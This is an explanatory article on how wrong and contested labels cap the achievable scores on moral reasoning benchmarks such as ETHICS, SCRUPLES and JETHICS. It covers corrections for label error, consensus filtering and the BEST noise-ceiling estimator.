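# Label noise ceilings and train-test overlap in moral reasoning benchmarks

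## What moral benchmarks ask and where their labels come from

A moral reasoning benchmark tests whether a language model judges conduct the way people do. It consists of *items*, each of which is a written situation with a question about it. Each item has a *label*, the answer that the benchmark records as correct, which usually comes from crowd workers (people who do short online tasks for small payments) or from votes on an internet forum. The model's score is the percentage of items on which its answer matches the label. No independent record of moral truth exists to check the labels against, so the score measures agreement with opinions collected from one group of people in one particular way.

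Two faults distort scores on moral benchmarks. Some labels are wrong or contested, so even a perfect judge loses points on them. A model can also score higher on test items that repeat or resemble its training data than it would on new cases. These errors can offset each other, so a single percentage doesn't show how much each contributed.

Benchmark builders normally divide their items into a training set and a test set. Researchers can then *fine-tune* a model, which means taking one that has already learned from a large body of text, training it further on the training items and their labels, and scoring it on the test items. They can instead *prompt* a model, which means leaving it unchanged and giving it an instruction, sometimes with a few solved examples. Scores from the two methods mean different things because a fine-tuned model can learn the annotators' habits from thousands of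 labels, whereas a prompted model can learn them only from the prompt and any benchmark text in its original training data.

### Label error and ambiguity

Suppose a benchmark labels the sentence "I gave back the extra change the clerk had handed me" as "wrong" because somebody misread it or clicked the wrong button. The same annotators would reject the label if they reread the sentence carefully. This is *label error*, and relabelling can fix it.

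Other disagreements reflect *ambiguity*, which is real disagreement among competent people that relabelling cannot remove. In *ProMoral-Bench*, a comparison of ways to prompt models on moral questions, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) made small edits to 200 short scenarios. Three team members independently judged whether each edit reversed the moral verdict, and all three agreed on 193. One of the other seven edits changed "snail" to "mosquito" in "I crushed a snail with my foot". Someone who thinks it cruel to crush a snail may or may not think the same of a mosquito, and neither answer is a mistake.

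*Label noise* consists of label error and ambiguity. The *noise ceiling* is the expected score of an ideal judge who knows how people would judge each item but not which labels the benchmark recorded. How far it falls below 100% depends heavily on how the builders chose items and collected labels.

### The construction of ETHICS

*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 English-language examples in five tasks. Four tasks are named after strands of moral philosophy, and the fifth covers everyday moral intuition.

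In the justice task, the model decides whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim of the form "X deserves Y because of Z", is reasonable. In some deontology items, one character asks another to do something, such as walk the dog, and the model judges whether a reply like "But the dog is sick" is a reasonable excuse. Other deontology items name a role, such as high school teacher, and a supposed duty that goes with it. In the virtue ethics task, the model reads a scenario and decides whether a character trait fits the person described. In the utilitarianism task, it decides which of two experiences is more pleasant for the person who has them. In the commonsense morality task, a narrator describes something they did, and the model decides whether they clearly should not have done it.

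Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases. They treated "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it, on the assumption that the text contains everything relevant. They kept away from divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote most of the items after passing a qualification test, and separate workers then labelled the items afresh. Items on which the second group disagreed too much went out. The threshold differed by task:

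| Task | Examples | Agreement required to keep an item | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 26,547 | 4 of 5 workers | every item in a group of four |
| Deontology | 25,296 | 4 of 5 workers | every item in a group of four |
| Virtue ethics | 38,000 | 3 of 3 workers, for each trait | all five traits of a scenario |
| Utilitarianism | 22,818 | a majority of 7 workers, on all comparisons in a set | each pair ranked correctly |
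| Commonsense morality, short items | about 10,000 | 4 of 5 workers | each scenario |
| Commonsense morality, long items | about 11,000 | 95% of at least 100 forum votes | each scenario |

A four-out-of-five agreement rule still lets through a good deal of disagreement. Suppose 70% of all eligible workers would call a scenario wrong and 30% would not. If five of them judge it independently, the chance that at least four call it wrong is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 53%, and the chance that at least four say the opposite is about 3%. So more than half of such scenarios would pass the filter, and roughly one in eighteen of those that pass would carry the minority's answer. The writers were instructed to write clear cases, which presumably kept the number of such scenarios low.

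The long commonsense items come instead from a Reddit forum where people recount a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues counted the upvotes on comments that gave a clear verdict, and kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them backed the same verdict. They also removed highly sexual or political stories, dropped stories that their posters had edited from the test sets, and balanced the two labels. The upvotes are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be, because readers see the comments before they vote and may follow one another.

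About 1,000 stories with votes split close to evenly (between 40% and 60%) went into a separate collection without labels. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to test whether models could tell controversial stories from uncontroversial ones, and the best model scored 69% on a measure where chance is 50%. Stories with agreement between 60% and 95% qualified for neither the labeled set nor this one. The long items in ETHICS are therefore the extreme cases of what people post on the forum, and good agreement with their labels is weak evidence of how a model would judge an ordinary, moderately contested story.

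Scores depend on the scoring rules as well as the labels. In utilitarianism and commonsense morality, each answer counts separately. Justice, deontology and virtue ethics use *exact-match scoring*, which gives the model credit for a group of items only if it answers every item in the group correctly. Coin-flip guessing scores 50% on commonsense morality but only 6.3% on justice, because the probability of guessing four items in a row correctly is (1/2)⁴. In virtue ethics, where one trait in five fits, the chance score is 8.2% for a guesser that accepts each trait with a probability of one in five (0.2 × 0.8⁴). Exact-match scoring also lowers the scores of competent models. A model that is right on 90% of single items would get about 66% of the groups of four right if its errors were independent.

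ETHICS has two test sets, Test and Hard Test. Test is the ordinary set and went through an additional round of consensus cleaning. Hard Test contains the items that two small reference models got most wrong, a selection method called adversarial filtration.

### Benchmarks that keep disagreement

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) uses the same Reddit forum but deliberately keeps the divisive stories. Its main collection has 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019. Readers on the forum give one of five verdicts: the author is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. *SCRUPLES* records how many readers gave each verdict, 626,714 judgments in all, and uses this distribution as the story's *soft label*. When a single label is needed, it uses the most common verdict. In one story, a man shut the door on a salesperson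 before the salesperson could speak. Seven commenters blamed the salesperson and none blamed the author.

Lourie and colleagues counted comments instead of upvotes, which Hendrycks and colleagues had used, and included only direct replies to the story to keep the judgments more independent. The median story has only eight judgments across five possible verdicts, so a single commenter can decide the label. A program extracted the judgments by searching for the forum's abbreviations, which introduced some error. When the team checked 625 comments by hand, 9% of those the program had labeled as blaming the story's author did not do so. Because no model can predict how a few commenters will split, the team also devised a way to estimate the best score possible on such data.

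A companion set, Dilemmas, has about 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the story titles. For each pair, five crowd workers judged which action was less ethical. In one pair, all five chose telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in a library over putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Many readers might hesitate over that pair, so a small panel's unanimous judgment can still leave doubt about an item.

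Three other benchmarks appear often in this field. Moral Stories gives a norm, a situation and two possible actions, one written to be moral and one to be immoral, and the model picks the moral one. Social Chemistry 101 collects everyday social situations, which the model rates on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. Each Moral Scenarios question covers two short scenarios. This benchmark is part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models.

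### Scores in 2020 and 2026

The model with the best average in 2020, a fine-tuned ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 71.0% on the ETHICS Test set and 47.9% on Hard Test. Hendrycks and colleagues described the models as "well below the performance ceiling", and the gap was so wide that the ceiling's exact position didn't matter. In the datasheet for ETHICS, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins and flaws, they answered "Unknown" when asked whether the dataset contained errors or noise.

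That average understates how well the 2020 models did on single judgments, because three of the five tasks use exact-match scoring. On commonsense morality, another fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-large, reached 90.4% on Test but only 63.4% on Hard Test.

Results from 2026 seem contradictory. Thomas and colleagues tested four models with ten prompt templates each, and every model scored above 92% on ETHICS with its best template. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested six OpenAI models on 100 ETHICS items in a pilot study and got scores between 67% and 84%. Their main study, which tested GPT-5 and two openly available models on a different sample, produced even lower scores.

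| Study | ETHICS items | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | all five tasks, averaged | fine-tuned; exact match on three tasks | 71.0% Test, 47.9% Hard Test |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | commonsense morality | fine-tuned; each item counts | 90.4% Test, 63.4% Hard Test |
| Thomas and colleagues | apparently short commonsense items | prompted; two permitted answers | 92.4% to 96.0%, best prompt for each model |
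| Huang and colleagues, pilot | 100 commonsense items | prompted; free verdict, scored by keyword | 67% to 84% |
| Huang and colleagues, main study | 400 items from the other four tasks | prompted; each item counts | 58.4% to 67.4% |

Thomas and colleagues and the pilot both appear to have used commonsense morality, so the choice of task does not explain the gap between their results. The answer format explains part of it. Thomas and colleagues required the model to end with "Acceptable" or "Unacceptable". In the pilot, the model completed the sentence "The action is morally..." in its own words and a program searched for keywords, so a verdict such as "morally questionable" could not be marked correct. But Huang and colleagues report that most of the errors were clear verdicts that disagreed with the label. The six models averaged 78.5%, so if fewer than half of the errors came from unreadable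 verdicts, even perfect reading of the answers would have left the average below about 89%.

Length is probably another cause. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4.1 used about 128 tokens (word fragments) per ETHICS item in ProMoral-Bench, including instructions, compared with about 605 per Scruples story, so the ETHICS items must have been short. In the pilot, some models answered "NTA", the Reddit forum's abbreviation for a verdict in the author's favour, which suggests that the sample included long forum stories. A story of several paragraphs gives a model more details to weigh and more opportunities to disagree with the voters. Chance also contributes, since a score of 80% on 100 items has a margin of error of about eight points either way, but this is too small to explain the whole gap between GPT-4o at 76% and GPT-4.1 at 96%.

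The questions also differed in wording. The ETHICS label records whether the narrator *clearly* should not have acted as described. Thomas and colleagues asked whether the behaviour was socially acceptable, and Huang and colleagues asked for a moral verdict. The answer for a mildly rude act could depend on which question was asked, even though its label stays the same.

Changing the prompt alone can change a score substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.8% on ETHICS with a template that had it plan before answering, and 72.4% with a five-stage template that had it pose and answer its own counterfactual questions. Thomas and colleagues ran the longest templates on only 50 to 100 items, so the lower figure is rough, but the 20-point difference is much larger than the gain on commonsense morality since 2020. That gain is less than six points over RoBERTa-large's 90.4% if the new items resemble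 the ordinary Test set, but it would be larger if many of them came from Hard Test.

The main study by Huang and colleagues shows how a low score can come from a mismatch with the annotators' conventions. GPT-5 got 84% of the deontology items right but only 40% of the virtue items. The label was "does not apply" for 88.3% of those virtue items, so a program that always gave this answer would have beaten GPT-5 by 48 points. All the models in the study accepted traits too readily by the benchmark's standard. ALBERT-xxlarge scored 64.1% on virtue ethics in 2020 under the much stricter exact-match rule, probably because fine-tuning had taught it how rarely a trait is labeled as applying, rather than because it understood character better.

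Scores vary more on other benchmarks. On Moral Stories, all six models in the pilot scored 100%, and GPT-5 scored 98.8% on the 400 items of the main study. Huang and colleagues call the benchmark trivially easy for language models because its writers built the moral contrast into each pair. But the openly available Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.9% on the same 400 items, no better than chance, which suggests trouble with the task format more than ignorance of right and wrong. On Scruples, which has five verdicts and divisive stories, each model in ProMoral-Bench scored between 59.0% and 65.6% with its best prompt. These scores cannot be compared with the 96% until we know how high a score the Scruples votes permit.

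The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures do not describe the strongest systems of late 2026, but they are high enough to make the ceiling a practical concern. If 3% of the labels in a two-answer test were wrong, a judge who was always right would score 97%, and GPT-4.1, at 96.0%, would be one point below that score rather than four points below 100%. To measure human agreement with the ETHICS labels, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers in India judge each short commonsense item in the Test set. The majority verdict matched the recorded label 93.9% of the time. They suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings, so the figure is a *human baseline*, the measured score of real people, and the noise ceiling may well be higher. On what appear to be similar items, GPT-4.1 agrees with the labels slightly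 more often than that panel did, and its remaining errors cannot be counted as moral mistakes until someone has checked the labels.

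## How wrong and contested labels limit the achievable score

Let e be the *label error rate*, the share of items with a wrong label. A perfect judge scores 1 − e, or 95% if 5% of the labels are wrong. Error rates of a few percent are realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular machine-learning test sets.

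### Correcting a score for wrong labels

An imperfect model loses points to wrong labels, but it also gains a few. A yes/no item has only two answers, so a model that misjudges a mislabeled item matches the label and earns the point. Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of items it judges correctly. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the label errors, its answer and the label are both right on a share a(1 − e) of the items, and both wrong on a share (1 − a)e. Its expected score s is the sum of the two:

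s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Solving for a gives

a = (s − e) / (1 − 2e)

A model that scores 90% on a benchmark with 5% wrong labels has a true accuracy of 0.85 / 0.90, or 94.4%. Out of 1,000 items, it answers about 944 correctly. It loses the point on 47 of those because the label is wrong, and it gains a point on 3 of its 56 real mistakes because the wrong label matches its answer.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. The correction comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It uses separate error rates for right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right, and reduces to the formula above when the two rates are equal. In that case, label errors pull every score toward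 50%, which understates accuracy for models that do better than chance and overstates it for models that do worse.

Label errors also shrink the accuracy gap between models to 1 − 2e times its true size. Two models whose true accuracies differ by 4 points will keep their order on a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, but will differ by 3.6 points. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, tested this linear relationship by training a neural network on a handwritten-digit dataset with 36% of its labels corrupted. They plotted the network's accuracy on corrupted labels against its accuracy on clean ones after each pass through the data, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

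Their formula also covers questions with more than two answers. If there are c possible answers and wrong labels are spread evenly among them, the factor becomes 1 − ce/(c − 1). On a test with five verdicts, like Scruples, a score of 90% with 5% wrong labels would mean a true accuracy of 94.7%. This is slightly higher than in the yes/no case because a wrong answer matches a wrong label only one time in four.

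The corrected figure is only as reliable as the estimate of e. For the model that scored 90%, a label error rate of 3% implies a true accuracy of 92.6%, and a rate of 7% implies 96.5%. If somebody estimates the rate at 5% by rechecking 200 labels and the model has answered 1,000 other items, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy extends about 3.6 points either way, mostly because so few labels were rechecked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the general formula becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens here as the error rate approaches 50%. At an error rate of 40%, a one-point change in the score moves the corrected accuracy by five points, and at 50% the labels carry no information, so the score can't be corrected.

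### Groups of related items

Exact-match scoring lowers the ceiling further, because a perfect judge gets credit for a group of four items only if all four labels are right. If label errors are independent and occur at rate e, the ceiling is (1 − e)⁴, which is 81.5% at an error rate of 5% and 87.4% at 3.3%. For groups of five, as in the virtue ethics task, the ceiling is 77.4% at an error rate of 5%.

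However, label errors may well cluster within groups. The four items of a justice group in ETHICS share an opening, and one that confuses annotators could lead to several wrong labels. Clustering would raise the ceiling, because four wrong labels in a group lower it no more than one does. With 5% of labels wrong, the ceiling for groups of four ranges from 80%, if no group contains more than one wrong label, to 95%, if the wrong labels fill whole groups. The figure for independent errors is close to the bottom of that range.

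A model's own mistakes compound in the same way. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) reports that GPT-4 matched 96% of single justice labels but only 86% of complete groups, close to the 85% that independent errors would produce (0.96⁴). Someone who saw only the group score might think GPT-4 got one question in seven wrong, when it had disagreed with one label in 25.

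Exact-match scoring magnifies the effect of label errors. In 2020 the best fine-tuned model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 59.9% of the justice groups right on the ordinary Test set, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. If its errors were independent, that would correspond to 88.0% of single items. If 5% of the labels were also wrong, the model's true accuracy would be 92.2% on single items, and it would have got 72% of the groups right on clean labels. The label errors would then have lowered its single-item score by 4 points and its exact-match score by 12.

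*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS with about 78,000 examples, also uses exact-match scoring for justice, deontology and virtue ethics. GPT-4o averaged 71.3%, which Takeshita and Rzepka interpret as a sign that even advanced models have room to improve their moral understanding in Japanese. The table below converts the group scores into approximate scores on single items, assuming that GPT-4o's errors were independent. It also gives *kappa*, which measures agreement between the workers who checked the labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

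| JETHICS task | Kappa | GPT-4o, as reported | GPT-4o, single items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 0.74 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Utilitarianism | 0.18 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Deontology, roles | 0.78 | 87.6% (groups of four) | about 97% |
| Deontology, requests | 0.61 | 53.2% (groups of four) | about 85% |
| Justice, desert | 0.61 | 72.8% (groups of four) | about 92% |
| Justice, impartiality | 0.78 | 53.2% (groups of four) | about 85% |
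| Virtue ethics | 0.59 | 44.5% (groups of five) | about 85% |

The average of the last column is about 90%, so most of the apparent shortfall comes from the scoring rule. If GPT-4o's mistakes cluster in certain groups, the true single-item scores are somewhat lower. GPT-4o's score on roles is above the 81.5% ceiling that independent label errors at a rate of 5% would impose, so the label error rate there must be below 5%, unless the wrong labels are concentrated in a few groups or GPT-4o makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

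### What a consensus filter lets through

The checkers agreed only slightly more than chance on the utilitarianism items in JETHICS. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute this to differences in what people find pleasant, and argue that the dataset's quality did not suffer because they dropped examples with split votes. ETHICS relies on a similar defence, since it kept most items only if four out of five workers agreed. How much such a filter helps depends on how divided people were to begin with.

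If five annotators each choose one of two labels by flipping a coin, at least four will agree in 12 of the 32 possible outcomes. A four-out-of-five rule would therefore keep 37.5% of the items on which annotators had no opinion. The next table repeats the calculation for items on which people lean one way, assuming that the five annotators are a random sample and answer independently.

| How people divide on an item | Chance that it passes | Passing items with the minority's label | The same, if the writer must also agree |
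|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 92% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| 80 to 20 | 74% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 70 to 30 | 56% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| 60 to 40 | 42% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| 50 to 50 | 37.5% | no minority | no minority |

The last column treats the item's writer as a sixth person from the same population, so on an item that divides people 70 to 30, the writer chooses the minority's answer with probability 0.3. This makes minority labels less likely to pass and more than halves their share of the items that do. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that four of the five relabelers had to agree, not whether the writer's intended label had to match.

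The filter works well against minority labels on items where at least 80% of people agree, but it lets many contested items through. Suppose that 90% of the submitted items divide people 98 to 2 and the other 10% divide them 60 to 40. After filtering, only 0.9% of the labels carry the minority's answer, so the benchmark looks very clean. But on 4.5% of the remaining items, 40% of people would disagree with the majority's answer, and the published labels don't show which items these are.

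JETHICS used three or four checkers and a majority vote. On an item that divides people 70 to 30, a majority of three independent checkers sides with the minority view 21.6% of the time. If Takeshita and Rzepka counted any disagreement as a split, only items with unanimous votes would remain, and with three checkers 7.3% of the surviving labels on such items would be the minority's. Their checkers also saw the proposed label and decided whether it fit, whereas the workers on ETHICS labeled each item afresh. A checker who is unsure may accept the proposed label, which would make the votes less independent than assumed here. Still, GPT-4o matched 93.4% of the utilitarianism labels. If its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, no more than about 6.6% of those labels can be wrong, so they seem more accurate than the low kappa would suggest.

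No filter of this kind catches a mistake that the annotators share. If the correct answer to an item depends on an idiom that most of them misread, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### Unequal and shared errors

The formula for true accuracy requires label errors to be equally common for both answers, which may not be true of a moral benchmark. Annotators who are quick to condemn, for example, would label many acceptable acts as wrong but few wrong acts as acceptable. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the overall error rate, e, as an average of the error rates for each answer, weighted by how common each answer is. A perfect judge still scores 1 − e, but imperfect models can be ranked in the wrong order.

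Suppose half the items in a test describe wrong acts, all correctly labeled, and half describe acceptable acts, a tenth of which are mislabeled "wrong", so 5% of all labels are incorrect. A lenient model that judges every acceptable act and 90% of the wrong acts correctly has a true accuracy of 95% but scores 90.0%. A strict model that judges every wrong act and 89% of the acceptable acts correctly has a true accuracy of 94.5% but scores 90.6%. The strict model scores higher because some of its mistakes on acceptable acts match the annotators' mistakes.

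Toner and Storkey prove that the best model on noisy labels is guaranteed to be the best on clean labels only if errors are equally likely for every answer and every item. When they swapped 42% of the labels unevenly and used the noisy labels to choose among decision trees, the chosen tree was 18% less accurate than the best one. Neural networks trained on the same data showed no such problem, so uneven errors do not always lead to the wrong choice. When a few percent of labels are wrong, the main risk is misranking models with close scores, such as two that differ by half a point.

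Shared mistakes do more to undermine the correction. For yes/no items, an exact identity holds without any assumption about independence. Let x be the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. The model earns points for these items without deserving them, and it loses points on the e − x items where it is right and the label is wrong. Hence

a = s − x + (e − x) = s + e − 2x

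If a model scores 90% and 5% of the labels are wrong, x can be anything from 0 to 5%, so the model's true accuracy can be between 85% and 95%. The 94.4% calculated earlier with the simple formula is near the top of that range, so the formula relies on an assumption that favours the model.

A model that shares the annotators' mistakes can also score higher than a perfect judge. If 5% of labels are wrong, a model that matches all the correct labels and three-fifths of the wrong ones scores 98% with a true accuracy of 97%. The simple formula would put its accuracy at 103%. An impossible result like this means the model shares some of the annotators' errors, the estimate of e is too high, or the sample was too small. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1% of its own labels are correct and notes that a score much above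 this would mean agreeing with the annotators' errors.

A model can share annotators' errors for several reasons. A fine-tuned model learns the habits of the people who labelled its training items, and a model whose training data included the benchmark may have memorised wrong labels. A model may also misread the same sentences that annotators misread. One JETHICS item describes shopping in midsummer *without* leaving any child in the car. The label is "acceptable", but GPT-4o called it unacceptable, presumably because the sentence closely resembles the familiar case of a child left in a hot car. A hurried annotator could easily make the same mistake, and the model's wrong answer would then have been scored as correct.

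Even without a common cause, errors can coincide because some items are hard for everyone. Suppose that 90% of items are easy, with no label errors and no model errors, while on the other 10% the labels and the model are each independently wrong 30% of the time. The label error rate is then 3%, the model's true accuracy is 97% and its score is 95.8%. The formula corrects this score to 98.7%, which is 1.7 points too high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) states that the correction requires the human label to be independent of the verdict under test, given the true answer.

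### Ambiguity and the Bayes error

All these formulas assume that each item has a right answer. Lee and colleagues state that they assume human disagreement is absent or already resolved, but this is often untrue of moral questions.

When people really disagree, statisticians describe the limit with the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach. If each item's label is the verdict of one randomly chosen person, and an item divides people 70 to 30, the best strategy is to give the majority's answer, which fails to match the label 30% of the time. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that, for questions with two answers, the Bayes error is the average of this minority share over all items. If a tenth of the items divide people 70 to 30 and everyone agrees on the rest, the Bayes error is 3% and the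 noise ceiling is 97%. A benchmark with no ambiguity and 3% random label errors has the same ceiling, so readers can't tell from the ceiling alone whether the limit comes from disagreement or from labeling mistakes.

Careful relabelling raises the ceiling by correcting wrong labels. Adding annotators to an ambiguous item also raises it, but only because the recorded label settles on the majority's view. A high ceiling therefore shows that the labels are predictable, but not that people accept them. For an item that divides people 70 to 30, an ideal judge matches the label 70% of the time if it comes from one person, 78.4% if it is the majority verdict of three, and 94.5% if at least four of five annotators had to agree on it. With a hundred independent votes, the figure would be almost 100%, although three people in ten would still reject the label.

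On contested items, the "true accuracy" a in the formulas can only mean the share of items on which the model agrees with the majority. A label can differ from the majority view because the annotator disagrees with it or because they record their answer wrongly. If a share m of people hold the majority view and a single annotator records the opposite of what they think with probability e, the label matches the majority view with probability m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e. For m = 70% and e = 5%, this is 68%.

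The Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve, depends on how the labels were produced, so a model can appear to beat it when the estimate comes from labels produced differently. Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using later labels from about 50 people per test image. A strong image classifier appeared to beat the estimate in all four two-class versions of the task that they tried. They first suspected that it had overfitted the test set, but its error was also below the estimate on a fresh set of images. They traced the discrepancy to how the images were labeled. The original labels came from search terms, and people then filtered out mistakes. The later annotators had to identify shrunken, blurry images and were less certain, so their disagreement overstated the uncertainty in the original labels. When Ishida and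 colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from the later annotators' answers, its error was equal to the Bayes error or slightly above it.

ETHICS has the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues collected their data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, so the votes of their Indian panel could not set a ceiling on GPT-4.1's score, however much the panelists disagreed. A valid ceiling needs several judgments per item from the population that supplied the labels, given under the same instructions.

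## Estimating the ceiling from several judgments per item

When several people have judged each item, the split in their answers shows roughly how well an ideal judge could do. Lourie and colleagues developed an estimator of this noise ceiling called BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus).

### How BEST works

Lourie and colleagues call the ideal judge the *oracle*. For each item, the oracle knows the probability that a randomly chosen member of the community would give each answer. For one story, the probabilities might be 60% for blaming its author, 30% for blaming the other person and 10% for the remaining three verdicts together. Finding the exact probabilities would require a vote of the whole community. A benchmark has only a few votes per item, so BEST estimates which probabilities are plausible from those votes.

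The estimate starts with a model of how people vote. If N people vote independently and each gives answer j with probability p_j, the vote counts follow a *multinomial distribution*, which extends the math of coin flips to more than two outcomes. For example, if people split 60 to 40 on an item, five voters will all choose the majority answer 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵).

BEST also needs a *prior*, a description of how people tend to divide on items across the collection. Lourie and colleagues use a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes how common each possible set of answer probabilities is. It has one positive parameter, α_j, for each answer. Their relative sizes determine how popular each answer is on average, and their sum determines how much items differ. When the sum is small, people nearly agree on most items, though on different answers, and when it is large, every item divides people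 in about the same way. For two answers, the Dirichlet distribution is called a beta distribution, and setting both parameters to 1 makes every division of opinion equally common.

Lourie and colleagues choose the parameters by *maximum likelihood*, meaning that a program searches for the values that make the observed vote counts most probable. The votes across the whole collection therefore affect how BEST treats each item. For example, if nearly all the stories have lopsided votes, a 3–0 vote probably reflects a real consensus.

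BEST then combines the prior with an item's own votes to get the *posterior*, which measures how plausible each set of probabilities is given the votes. If the prior is Dirichlet with parameters α_j, an item with Y_j votes for answer j has a Dirichlet posterior with parameters α_j + Y_j. The program draws one set of probabilities from each item's posterior, uses it as the oracle's prediction, and scores the oracle against the recorded labels. If the metric requires a single answer, the oracle gives the most probable one. The program repeats this 2,000 to 10,000 times and averages the scores.

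### An example with five votes

Suppose five people judge each yes/no item and the majority's answer becomes the label. Let p be the share of all people who agree with the label, and assume a uniform prior on p. If k of the five votes support the label, the posterior for p is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and 6 − k. The oracle matches the label when p is above one half. After a 5–0 vote, the probability that they match is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98.4%.

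| Vote | Average estimate of p | Oracle matches the majority label | Oracle matches one new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 85.7% | 98.4% | 85.9% |
| 4–1 | 71.4% | 89.1% | 73.4% |
| 3–2 | 57.1% | 65.6% | 65.6% |

If 50% of the items have 5–0 votes, 30% have 4–1 votes and 20% have 3–2 votes, the ceiling is 0.5 × 98.4% + 0.3 × 89.1% + 0.2 × 65.6%, or about 89%.

The estimates of p come from the formula (k + 1)/(N + 2), where N is the number of votes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) applies the same formula to 1,200 test items for hate-speech detection, each with three to six votes. For a 5–0 vote, the formula gives 85.7% instead of 100%, because five votes cannot rule out a sizeable minority who would disagree.

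The last column applies if the benchmark uses one randomly chosen person's answer as the label. The ceiling for the same items would then be 78.1%, so a ceiling calculated under one labeling rule can't be used to interpret a score calculated under another.

BEST would fit the prior to these items by maximum likelihood instead of using a uniform one. A uniform prior implies that 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes are equally common, but half of these votes are unanimous. The fit would lower both of the prior's parameters to about 0.47, which makes near-unanimity more common, and would raise the ceiling to a little over 90%.

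### The ceilings for Scruples

Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated votes, for which they could calculate the oracle's true score. When the simulation imitated the Scruples stories, the estimate of accuracy was off by 0.1% of its true value. The error was 1.1% with only three votes per item, and also 1.1% when the true prior was a mixture of several Dirichlet distributions instead of one.

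They reported the results on the real data in two other metrics. *Macro F1* is the average of a score from 0 to 1 for each verdict. The score combines how often the model is right when it gives that verdict with the share of that verdict's stories it finds. "More information needed", with 2.1% of the votes, counts as much as blaming the other person, with 54.4%. *Cross-entropy* compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answers with the actual votes, and lower is better. In the simulations, BEST's error was at most 3.1% for macro F1 and 1.1% for cross-entropy.

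The table shows the test results for Anecdotes (the stories) and Dilemmas (the pairs of actions). RoBERTa was the best language model Lourie and colleagues tried. They fine-tuned one version on each item's most common verdict and another on all the votes.

| | Anecdotes, macro F1 | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Dilemmas, macro F1 | Dilemmas, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, most common verdicts | 0.305 | 1.046 | 0.746 | 0.577 |
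| RoBERTa, all votes | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| Human baseline | 0.490 | not reported | 0.804 | not reported |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

On Dilemmas, the better model was 0.021 below the human baseline but 0.063 below the ceiling. Anyone who took the human baseline as the limit would have missed two-thirds of the room for improvement. On Anecdotes, the best macro F1 was less than half the ceiling.

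A program that predicted the overall frequency of each verdict for every Anecdotes story, without reading any of them, would have a cross-entropy of about 1.13. RoBERTa's 1.030 covers only about a quarter of the distance from there to the ceiling. The paper's table lists 1.609 for a baseline of this kind, which is the score from assigning equal probability to all five verdicts. Measured from 1.609, RoBERTa appears to have covered two-thirds of the distance, so the table makes the language models look more impressive than they should.

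The macro F1 ceiling of 0.707 is not a strict maximum. The oracle always gives the most probable verdict, which is the best strategy for accuracy but not necessarily for macro F1. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge this and say they followed common practice. A judge who gave the rare verdicts more often might score higher.

These results also help interpret the scores of 59.0% to 65.6% that Thomas and colleagues reported for four recent models on Scruples. Lourie and colleagues did not publish an accuracy ceiling, but it is presumably above 70.7%, because the rare verdicts lower macro F1 more than they lower accuracy. If the recent scores are accuracies on similar stories, the best of the four models is at least five points below the ceiling. It is 34 points below 100%, and much of that gap reflects disagreement among the voters.

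### Why people score below the ceiling

The oracle predicts what most people would say, whereas a person asked for a moral judgment gives their own opinion. When people split 70 to 30 on an item, those in the minority will often disagree with the label even if they read carefully and answer honestly. A panel reduces this problem because individual differences partly cancel out, but a small panel can still side with the minority.

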